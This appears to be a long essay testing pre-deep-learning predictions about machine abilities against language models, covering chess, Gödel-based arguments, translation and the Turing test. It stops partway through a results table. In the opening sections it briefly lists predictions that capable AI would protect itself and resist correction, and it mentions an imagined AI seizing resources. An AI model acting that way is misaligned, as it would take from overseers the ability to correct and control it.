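# How pre-deep-learning predictions about capability coupling held up against language models

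## What the predictions said and how they can be checked

From the 1950s to the early 2010s, researchers and philosophers made many predictions about which abilities would appear together in an intelligent machine. Some argued that a machine could not play strong chess, or follow an ordinary conversation, without most of the rest of a human mind. Others argued that a machine able to write programs would soon rewrite itself into something far cleverer than any person. For most of that period nobody could check these predictions, because no machine had those abilities. Language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, now have many of them, so researchers can check which ones arrived without the others.

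A *coupling claim* is a claim that one ability cannot appear without another, or will soon bring another with it. Such claims take three forms:

- *Requirement claim:* a machine cannot do A unless it has B. An everyday version: nobody can sing in tune without being able to hear.
- *Consequence claim:* a machine that can do A will also have, or soon get, B. A child who learns to read will soon be able to spell.
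- *Order claim:* A will not arrive until just before B, or after it. A child will not tie shoelaces until shortly before learning to write, or later.

Hearing is part of how a singer stays in tune, and reading gives a child practice with spelled words. Tying laces doesn't help with writing, but both require the same control of the fingers. Finding A without B counts against all three claims, though how long an observer has to wait varies. One deaf singer who holds a tune refutes the requirement claim immediately. A reader who cannot spell refutes the consequence claim only after "soon" has passed, and predictors often left "soon" vague. Finding B without A refutes none of the claims. For example, many people who hear well sing badly.

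Seven predictions about machines were specific enough to check. Four are requirement claims: that chess and mathematics need a whole mind, that understanding language needs general intelligence, that grammar needs built-in symbolic rules, and that word meaning needs a body and senses. Two are consequence claims: that a machine that could program would rapidly redesign itself, and that capable systems would pursue goals and protect themselves. The last is an order claim, that moral understanding would come only with the power to resist correction.

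### Why people expected bundles

Humans were the only general intelligence anyone could study. A person who plays strong chess can also hold a conversation, read a map and notice that a friend is upset, so it was natural to suppose that chess draws on the same underlying abilities as those other tasks. But strong players may have had those other capacities because they were human, not because chess requires them. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the same point about IQ tests in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Even if skill at test puzzles goes with wider abilities in people, that is a correlation within one species, so a machine's high score doesn't justify the conclusion that a person's would.

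People generalised about machines from a limited sample too. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists claims that machines would never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour, use words properly or learn from experience. Turing wrote that people seldom offered any support for these claims. He suggested that they had seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

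A third reason was probably the way people wrote programs. Turing explained that to make a machine copy a complex human operation, one asks a person how it is done and translates the answer into instructions. But people explain one ability in terms of others. A chess player explaining a move, for example, will mention plans, judgement and the memory of similar positions. A programmer working from that answer would reasonably conclude that a chess program needs all three, so a requirement claim may have been a list of the parts the programmer expected to build.

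### Which texts count as early

Historians usually date the breakthrough of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, a network that recognised the contents of photographs. The historian Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the share of leading computer vision papers using neural networks went from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

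Deep learning changed language processing somewhat later. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, a history of the field, Manning (2022) describes hand-built systems of rules up to about 1992, then two decades of statistics gathered from text, then neural networks from 2013. Manning places the decisive change in 2018, when networks began to learn from unlabelled text on a very large scale. So 2012 is, if anything, an early cut-off for predictions about language.

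Neural networks were known long before deep learning. Frank Rosenblatt was building simple ones in the late 1950s. Most AI researchers had given up on them by the early 1970s, and cognitive scientists revived them in the 1980s. But almost nobody foresaw how capable they would become. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the computer scientist Aaronson says he missed it too. He recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, seemed to expect progress to come from someone discovering a revolutionary key rather than from enlarging neural networks. Aaronson was defending his own 2009 remarks, so he had a reason to stress how few people had done better.

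A few texts from 2013 and 2014 belong with the earlier ones because they are about programs that people design by hand. They typically discuss a *seed AI*, a hypothetical initial program, written by people, that rewrites itself into a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds people in almost all intellectual work). Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, took credit for the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Two years after AlexNet, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was still asking in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether people could build a seed AI and engineer its initial conditions so that humanity would survive the result.

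### How developers make a language model

The first stage is *pretraining*. Developers collect a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They also set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. The weights are random at first, so the network's predictions are too. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process billions of times.

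Manning argues that a task as simple as predicting the next word can teach a model a lot because almost any knowledge helps with it. Grammar narrows down the next word, and so does knowing that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya or that seven times eight is fifty-six, when the text depends on those facts.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. *Post-training* turns it into a model that answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical manual, describes three methods. Developers can train the model on examples of good answers, reward answers that score well with a second model trained on people's preferences, or reward success on tasks that an ordinary program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report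 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, rather than from size alone.

Developers can then run the model as an *agent*, in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

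Turing saw that writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might complete a machine able to pass for human in conversation, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket." That comes to about a billion digits. He suggested writing a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it, and added that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

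This difference affects how abilities are coupled. In a hand-written program, a programmer writes each ability and decides which others it depends on. A language model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on text or, in post-training, to raise a score. Two abilities may appear together because the same texts exercise both, or years apart because text offers plenty of practice at one and little at the other. Nearly all of what the model can do is stored in its weights rather than in the source code, which a seed AI was supposed to understand and improve.

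### How to score a prediction

The singing example can serve as a trial case. The first thing to write down is the exact claim, with its author's qualifications: nobody can sing in tune without being able to hear. Next comes the mechanism that is supposed to link the two abilities, which here is that singers listen to their own pitch and correct it. Then, before looking at any results, one settles what would count against the claim, for instance a singer, deaf from birth, who holds a tune. After that the evidence allows one of four verdicts:

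- *Failed:* A has appeared without B. The deaf singer stays in tune with nothing to replace hearing.
- *Held:* A has appeared, B has come with it as predicted, and the evidence fits the mechanism.
- *Held in changed form:* there is a link, but it is narrower than the author thought or runs through something else. The deaf singer stays in tune by watching a pitch meter, so singing needs feedback but not ears.
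- *Untested:* no system yet has A, or nobody can tell whether a system with A has B.

Coupling claims are easier to refute than to confirm. If a company trains a model on both computer code and medical questions, the model will be good at both, but this is no evidence that learning to program also produces medical ability. To support the claim that one capability is a consequence of another, the second capability has to appear without being trained for, or at least earlier or more strongly than its training would explain. Checking such a claim therefore requires a record of how the model acquired the second capability, as well as evidence that it did.

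Test results also depend on the model's stage of training. A base model that fails to answer a question may still have the knowledge. Predictions about what a machine would do when left to act need to be tested on agents, because conversation alone doesn't show what a model would do with tools.

### When someone redefines the ability

The main difficulty in checking these predictions is that a defender can rescue almost any coupling claim by changing what the ability means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a joke about this habit attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Béchard (2025), in *Scientific American*'s "Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence", notes that people stopped treating chess as a proxy for thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 got little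 news coverage when it decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. Turing observed in 1950 that people stop being impressed by what a machine does once they learn its method, because the method, which must be mechanical, strikes them as "really rather base."

But not every retreat of this kind rescues the prediction. Suppose someone predicts that chess requires general intelligence, and then a machine that can do nothing else wins at chess. If they reply that chess never needed intelligence, they have given up the prediction, though it may sound like they are moving the goalposts. Someone who replies that the machine isn't really playing chess keeps the prediction. But if "really playing" now means playing with general intelligence, the prediction is true by definition, and no machine could count against it.

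A fair check holds predictors to the test they accepted at the time. Turing set an unusually good example by replacing the vague question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator, communicating only in writing, tries to tell a machine from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

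He also took up the harder question of whether his opponents would accept the test. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson refused to agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt." Turing imagined questioning a sonnet-writing machine about its choice of words, and guessed that Jefferson would not dismiss good answers as an easy contrivance. But Jefferson's condition requires the machine to write because of what it feels. Questions and answers can't establish that it feels anything, so a claim worded this way stays untested however well a machine writes.

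Many predictors named no test, so the best substitute is the examples they gave, such as a sentence they thought a machine could not interpret or a puzzle they thought it could not solve. Those examples have been in print for decades, often with the answers beside them, and are probably in the training data of models trained on much of the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem, contamination, among the reasons common tests are poor guides to ability. A tester should therefore write new examples of the same kind.

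The standard also has to be equally strict for both abilities. Anyone who accepts good conversation as proof that a machine understands language cannot then demand proof of an inner essence before granting it general intelligence. One strange mistake doesn't show that an ability is missing, either. People fall for optical illusions, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, and nobody takes this as evidence against human intelligence. A tester needs to measure the machine's success rate over many fresh items and compare it with people's rate on the same items.

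## The claim that chess and mathematics need a whole mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever be able to beat everyone at it. Some programs might beat everyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one of them might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

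This is an unusually clear requirement claim, because a program that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else would refute it.

### Jumping out of the system

Hofstadter's reason was that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means to stop following the rules of a task and look at the task itself. He illustrated this with a puzzle in which the player starts with the letters MI and tries to reach MU using four rules. One rule doubles everything after the M, and another replaces three I's in a row with a U. A program that only applies the rules will produce strings forever, while a person eventually gets suspicious and starts thinking about the rules. The number of I's starts at one, and the rules can only double it, reduce it by three or leave it alone, so it is never a multiple of three. MU can't be reached because it has no I's, and zero is a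 multiple of three.

Hofstadter also described a computer chess tournament in which the weakest program lost every game but could recognise a hopeless position and resign, while the others played on to checkmate. Resigning is a small jump out of the system of making moves. Hofstadter thought a program with the full ability to jump out of systems could not be confined to one game, since it could always step back from chess and question whether to keep playing.

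Hofstadter's reason for thinking that winning at chess takes such an ability came from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player he had befriended. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once Hofstadter's doctoral student, gives the history in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Hearst had studied how experts differ from chess programs. Experts calculate fairly little and see at a glance what kind of position they face and what kind of plan it calls for. *Perception in Chess* (1973), by William Chase and Herbert Simon, had shown something similar. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put most of the pieces back from memory, and a beginner only about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner.

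Hearst concluded that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts. The evidence of the mid-1970s supported him, since the best programs relied on calculating ahead and played like good amateurs.

### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half points to two and a half. The journalist James Somers, in a profile of Hofstadter that The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) quotes, describes the method as brute force. In outline, the machine chose a move like this:

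1. It listed every legal move in the position, typically about 35.
2. For each move it listed the opponent's legal replies, then its own replies to those, and so on for many moves.
3. At the end of each line of play it scored the resulting position, adding up points for things like the pieces left on the board, the safety of each king and the arrangement of the pawns.
4. It worked back from these scores to the present, assuming that Deep Blue would always choose the highest score available and the opponent the lowest.
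5. Along the way it skipped lines that could no longer affect the choice.
6. It played the move with the best score.

Suppose Deep Blue has only two moves, a knight move and a bishop move. After the knight move, the opponent can choose between positions worth +1 and +2 to Deep Blue. The opponent will choose +1, so the knight move is worth +1. After the bishop move, the first reply Deep Blue examines leads to a position worth −1. The bishop move is therefore worth −1 at best, and Deep Blue can drop it without examining any other reply.

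With 35 choices each time, there are about 1.8 billion sequences of six moves (three by each side) and 3.4 billion billion sequences of twelve. If the program examines the best moves first, skipping cuts the number of sequences it must examine to about the square root of the total, so looking twelve moves ahead takes about as much work as looking six ahead without skipping. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, write in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined 126 million positions a second on average during the match. In three minutes it could look about twelve moves ahead, and further along forcing lines.

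People had put knowledge about chess into the scoring, but the machine could do little with it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote about Deep Blue after it lost an earlier match to Kasparov in 1996, notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the program could only generate the next move. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one (it never will, because bishops move diagonally).

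Hofstadter acknowledged that the prediction had failed. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told *The New York Times* shortly after the 1996 match. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. According to Mitchell, he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

Davis agreed that the prediction had failed but thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. He pointed out that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and steering play there. Davis added that even if a later program overcame this strategy, a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may be true, but Hofstadter's prediction was about what chess requires, not what abstraction is good for.

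Deep Blue had succeeded without the kind of perception Hearst described. Later programs had something like it and still weren't general. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning from a given position and which moves deserve attention. That let it beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each of its three games and could do nothing else. Hearst was right that perceiving patterns helps, but a machine can perceive patterns in chess without being able to perceive them elsewhere.

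### Language models at the chessboard

Unlike Deep Blue, language models can discuss poetry at length, but most of them play chess like amateurs. This doesn't refute Hofstadter's prediction a second time, because he never wrote that general ability would bring good chess. It does show that general ability and chess skill can differ widely in the same system.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

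$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 therefore means about ten points out of eleven. Club players mostly fall between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters are around 2500 or higher.

A language model usually receives a chess game as text and has to work out where the pieces are. If it loses track, it may try to move a piece that isn't there. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) mentions a chess model based on GPT-2, an early language model, that lost every game to the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves.

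In August 2025 Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. It allowed no tools, so the models couldn't run a chess engine, and nothing checked that their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that the organisers also ran more than forty games between each pair of models in the background to rank them. The Spectator's chess column described the contestants as "out of their depth". In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested over 50 models, o3 on its low reasoning setting achieved a rating of only 758 against chess engines.

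In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of the Kaggle chess ranking, well ahead of the previous generation. In April, Doroshenko (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first in another ranking in *AI Benchmark Digest*, with a rating of 1869. That would be the level of a strong club player if the rating were equivalent to a human one. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these results and may well play better.

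These ratings come from different opponents and different rules, so comparing them is risky. In 2023 Mathieu Acher estimated that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo played at about 1750, almost a thousand points above o3's score two years later. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much weaker model in general, but Acher had it continue the written record of a game, which is very close to what models do in pretraining. *LLM CHESS* required models to choose actions in a conversation, such as asking to see the board. Even among people, different chess tests can rank players differently. Epoch AI, a research group, gave about 20 hard puzzles to five players. One rated 2035 solved 75 percent of them, and one rated 2265 solved 50 percent.

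Google's page describes the models as relying on pattern recognition and "intuition" to play chess, much like people, and notes that their written reasoning mentions king safety and pawn structure. If that description is right, they play in roughly the way Hearst thought necessary, but far worse than machines that play differently. The written reasoning is weak evidence for the description, though, because a model can learn to write sensibly about king safety from chess books and still choose its moves in some other way.

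*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* trained a network of the same type as a language model on chess, and it reached an estimated rating of 2630, stronger than about 90 percent of grandmasters. So the design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess well. General-purpose models are probably worse at chess than at writing or programming just because they have been trained on it less.

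A Princeton system shows how separate the skills can be even inside one program. In October 2026 Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen released Queen, a model that plays at 2697 Elo and explains its moves in words. Inside Queen, a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero examines the board, and a small language model turns the result into a move and a reason. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that when the Princeton team removed the engine's network, the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games and its rating fell to 514.

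### Hofstadter in 2023

After Deep Blue, Hofstadter still believed that machines were nowhere near a human mind. He publicly changed his view in Amy Jo Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and came to see AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He had expected that to take hundreds of years. He then saw Deep Blue, programs that beat the best Go players, good machine translation and finally ChatGPT, and he called the collapse of his core beliefs traumatic. He also feared that far more intelligent machines would soon eclipse humanity, and said he thought about this every day.

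His reason went back to a program he wrote in the 1960s, which strung random words together into grammatical sentences. He decided that its words had no meaning because nothing connected them to the world. He thought words get meaning when a system uses them in a way that consistently tracks real things. By 2023 he believed that chatbots were doing this a great deal of the time, although he had just seen ChatGPT give a false proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). He told Kim that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew where on it the present systems were.

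This is another series of claims that one ability requires another. Deep Blue had disproved one of Hofstadter's own claims of this kind by playing superb chess without thinking. Perhaps something can also use words meaningfully without being conscious. Meaning seems to require consciousness because the two go together in people, and chess had seemed to require a mind for the same reason.

Hofstadter was surprised partly because signals pass through a language model's network in one direction only, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from such a network. His books explain the self as a kind of loop. A language model does have a loop, but it runs through the text, since each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next one.

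### The argument from Gödel's theorem

By the time computers could beat the best chess players, some philosophers and scientists had made a more ambitious argument about mathematics, that a mathematician can see truths no computer can prove. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose concluded from this that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, probably one involving quantum gravity, and that consciousness depends on that process.

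Penrose made a similar argument from chess. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a position in which White has far fewer pieces but is safe behind an unbroken wall of pawns. White can draw just by moving the king around, as any beginner can see. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, played White and captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this as a sign that the machine calculated without understanding.

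The main argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the same statements about numbers as a certain mathematician.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so what it can prove is whatever follows from some formal system F, which is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them.
3. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
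4. Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Then F cannot prove G. If it could, it could also check that proof by calculation and so prove that G has a proof. But that amounts to the denial of G, and F would be inconsistent.
5. So F has no proof of G, which means that G is true.
6. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
7. The mathematician can therefore establish something the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works against any machine.

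The standard reply is that the mathematician has only shown that G is true *if F is consistent*, which the machine can prove too. To establish G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning written as a program, which might be huge and incomprehensible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), a year before Lucas's article. Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that they led to a contradiction.

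Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the way a machine would be. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would prove that two and two make five, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one of the claims that led to it. But a programmer can program a machine to do the same. And someone who must wait for contradictions to appear evidently didn't know beforehand that there were none.

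Penrose's 1994 book offered a version meant to avoid this problem. It starts with mathematicians who are certain that their own methods prove only truths, and who suppose that F describes those methods. They apply Gödel's construction to F with that supposition added, which gives a statement that F cannot prove even with the supposition. But they have just proved the statement from the same supposition, so F cannot describe their methods. The philosopher David Chalmers traced the fault to the mathematicians' certainty. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he argued that any reasoner who is certain of its own soundness, and can reason about its own beliefs, will run into a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine. The contradiction is therefore no reason to deny that the reasoner is a machine.

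In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had also rejected Lucas's argument. One can give the machine G as a new axiom. The improved machine then has its own unprovable statement, which one can add too, and a program can do the adding. Eventually the pattern of additions becomes too complicated for any fixed method to continue, but Hofstadter saw no reason to think that people could continue it either. Gödel himself was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't claim that his theorem proved it.

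### What machines proved in 2026

The reply to Lucas and Penrose refutes their argument but doesn't show that a machine can do mathematics well. Showing that required building one, and in 2026 AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitable square grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) credits the model with the disproof and reports that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

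The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is about functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind will always undo the first. By July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample that works in three or more dimensions. Such a counterexample can be checked by computing the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, which means no function can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao remarks in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.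 The mathematical results are therefore harder to dismiss as brute force than the victory of Deep Blue, which won largely that way.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of these problems, and writers on AI risk had imagined a machine seizing the world's resources to prove it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at complex numbers with real part one half, apart from certain well-understood points. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

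Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The checking was largely mechanical because the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program verifies each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with his own computer checks, and also confirmed a 76,000-line version and a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

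Lean can't prove that its own logic is consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Mathematicians who accept the certificate are trusting that the logic is consistent, just as they trust their own reasoning.

### Deep proofs and consciousness

The claim that machines cannot find deep proofs has turned out to be false. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the separate question of whether machines can find such proofs without being conscious.

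Gödel's theorem never ruled out a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The argument of Lucas and Penrose identifies one kind of statement that each machine cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be of that kind for Lean. A program that listed every possible text in Lean and checked each one would eventually have reached a proof, but the search would have taken longer than the stars will last. The results contradict Penrose's broader view that finding and judging new mathematics takes a kind of insight that no computation has. Someone or something had to choose which ideas to pursue among an astronomical number of useless ones. Alpöge made some of those choices in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a defender of Penrose could still credit the insight to a human. That defense fails for the unit distance problem if, as The Decoder reports, the model produced the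 disproof itself.

Penrose's picture combines three ideas: that finding deep proofs takes insight, that insight takes consciousness, and that no computation is conscious. Claude and OpenAI's models found their proofs by computation on ordinary computer chips, so at least one of these ideas must be wrong. Perhaps the models worked without insight, in which case deep mathematics needs less of it than mathematicians thought. Perhaps insight doesn't require consciousness. Or perhaps some computations are conscious, as Hofstadter had begun to suspect in 2023. The proofs don't show which, because Lean would certify the same proof in all three cases.

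It is also unclear whether mathematics at this level needs broad abilities. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, showed that chess does not. But Claude and Fable are general-purpose models that also write essays and computer programs. DeepMind's much more specialised AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but olympiad problems are well below the level of open research questions. A specialised program that settled a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would show that mathematics, like chess, does not need broad abilities.

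## The claim that understanding language needs general intelligence

Understanding language looked like a much more reliable sign of general intelligence than playing chess, because a sentence can be about anything, while a chess program needs to know only about chess. According to this argument, a machine would need most of what an ordinary person knows about the world, and the ability to reason with that knowledge, to translate a story, hold a conversation or even work out what "it" refers to.

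### The box in the pen

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study machine translation, and he was probably the first person to work on it full time. By the end of the decade he had decided that its main goal, automatic translation as good as a skilled human's, was out of reach. He explained why in an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), using a short story about a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen."

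Bar-Hillel supposed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Many languages have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. English speakers choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel thought they can do this because they know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Dictionaries and grammars leave such facts out, and he claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer choose correctly.

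Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum launched machine translation research, had hoped that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel called this a prejudice. His own example isn't ideal for showing it, since a program might choose the playpen just because "toy" appears near playpens more often than near ink. But a version without that clue is easy to write, such as one in which a plumber finds a missing ladder in the pen.

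Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as fanciful because people know more facts than anybody could write down. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all in memory, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment. He recommended instead building machines to assist human translators.

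Translation programs took more than half a century to get close to the goal he had ruled out. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its neural network translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk checked this in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to compare whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Microsoft's program had translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't use information from earlier sentences.

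Language models take in the whole text. By 2024 they were among the best systems in the main annual translation contest, whose organisers summed up the results as "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". They also do well on Bar-Hillel's problem of translating words with several meanings. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), Vivek Iyer, Pinzhen Chen and Alexandra Birch tested them on sentences containing such words. After some adaptation to the task, the models matched or beat the leading dedicated translation systems in four of five language directions.

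Bar-Hillel's prediction about computers failed, but his claim that good translation requires broad knowledge seems to have held in a changed form. A model translating "pen" has only the surrounding words as input, as Weaver had hoped. But it processes them with weights trained on a vast amount of text, in which people put toys in playpens and ink in fountain pens. Those weights supply much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need an encyclopedia for, and nobody had to write it out for the computer.

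### Problems as hard as all of AI

Bar-Hillel argued that translation needs wide knowledge and the ability to draw inferences from it. Later researchers often made the stronger claim that language needs all the abilities of a human mind. They called a problem *AI-complete* if solving it was as hard as building human-level general intelligence. In a 1988 paper, John Mallery of MIT credited the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo.

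Montalvo modeled the term "AI-complete" on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in a very large sudoku grid. Some of these problems are NP-complete: a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. By analogy, solving one AI-complete problem would mean solving the rest of AI too. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gave two examples in the early 1990s: seeing as well as a human, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human.

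Showing that a problem is NP-complete requires a proof that every problem in NP can be converted into it. Nobody proved anything like this for language, but there is an informal argument that understanding language needs general intelligence. People can put almost any problem into words, so they could give it to a machine that converses. If the machine always answered well, it would have solved the problem.

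The argument works only if "conversing" includes giving good answers on every subject. Most people can't design a bridge or diagnose a rare disease, but nobody concludes that they don't understand English. A machine that understood language as well as they do might also be unable to design a bridge. If understanding language does include giving expert answers on every subject, it is AI-complete by definition, so the claim predicts nothing.

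### Passing the Turing test

Turing chose conversation for his test because it lets an interrogator bring up almost any subject. He predicted that by around 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time, but no program was close by then. Even with early language models, interrogators who could compare the machine directly with a person identified it more than 90 percent of the time.

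In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test close to Turing's own. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and a machine at once, and after five minutes had to decide which was human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

The experiment tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The other prompt also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

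| Machine | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
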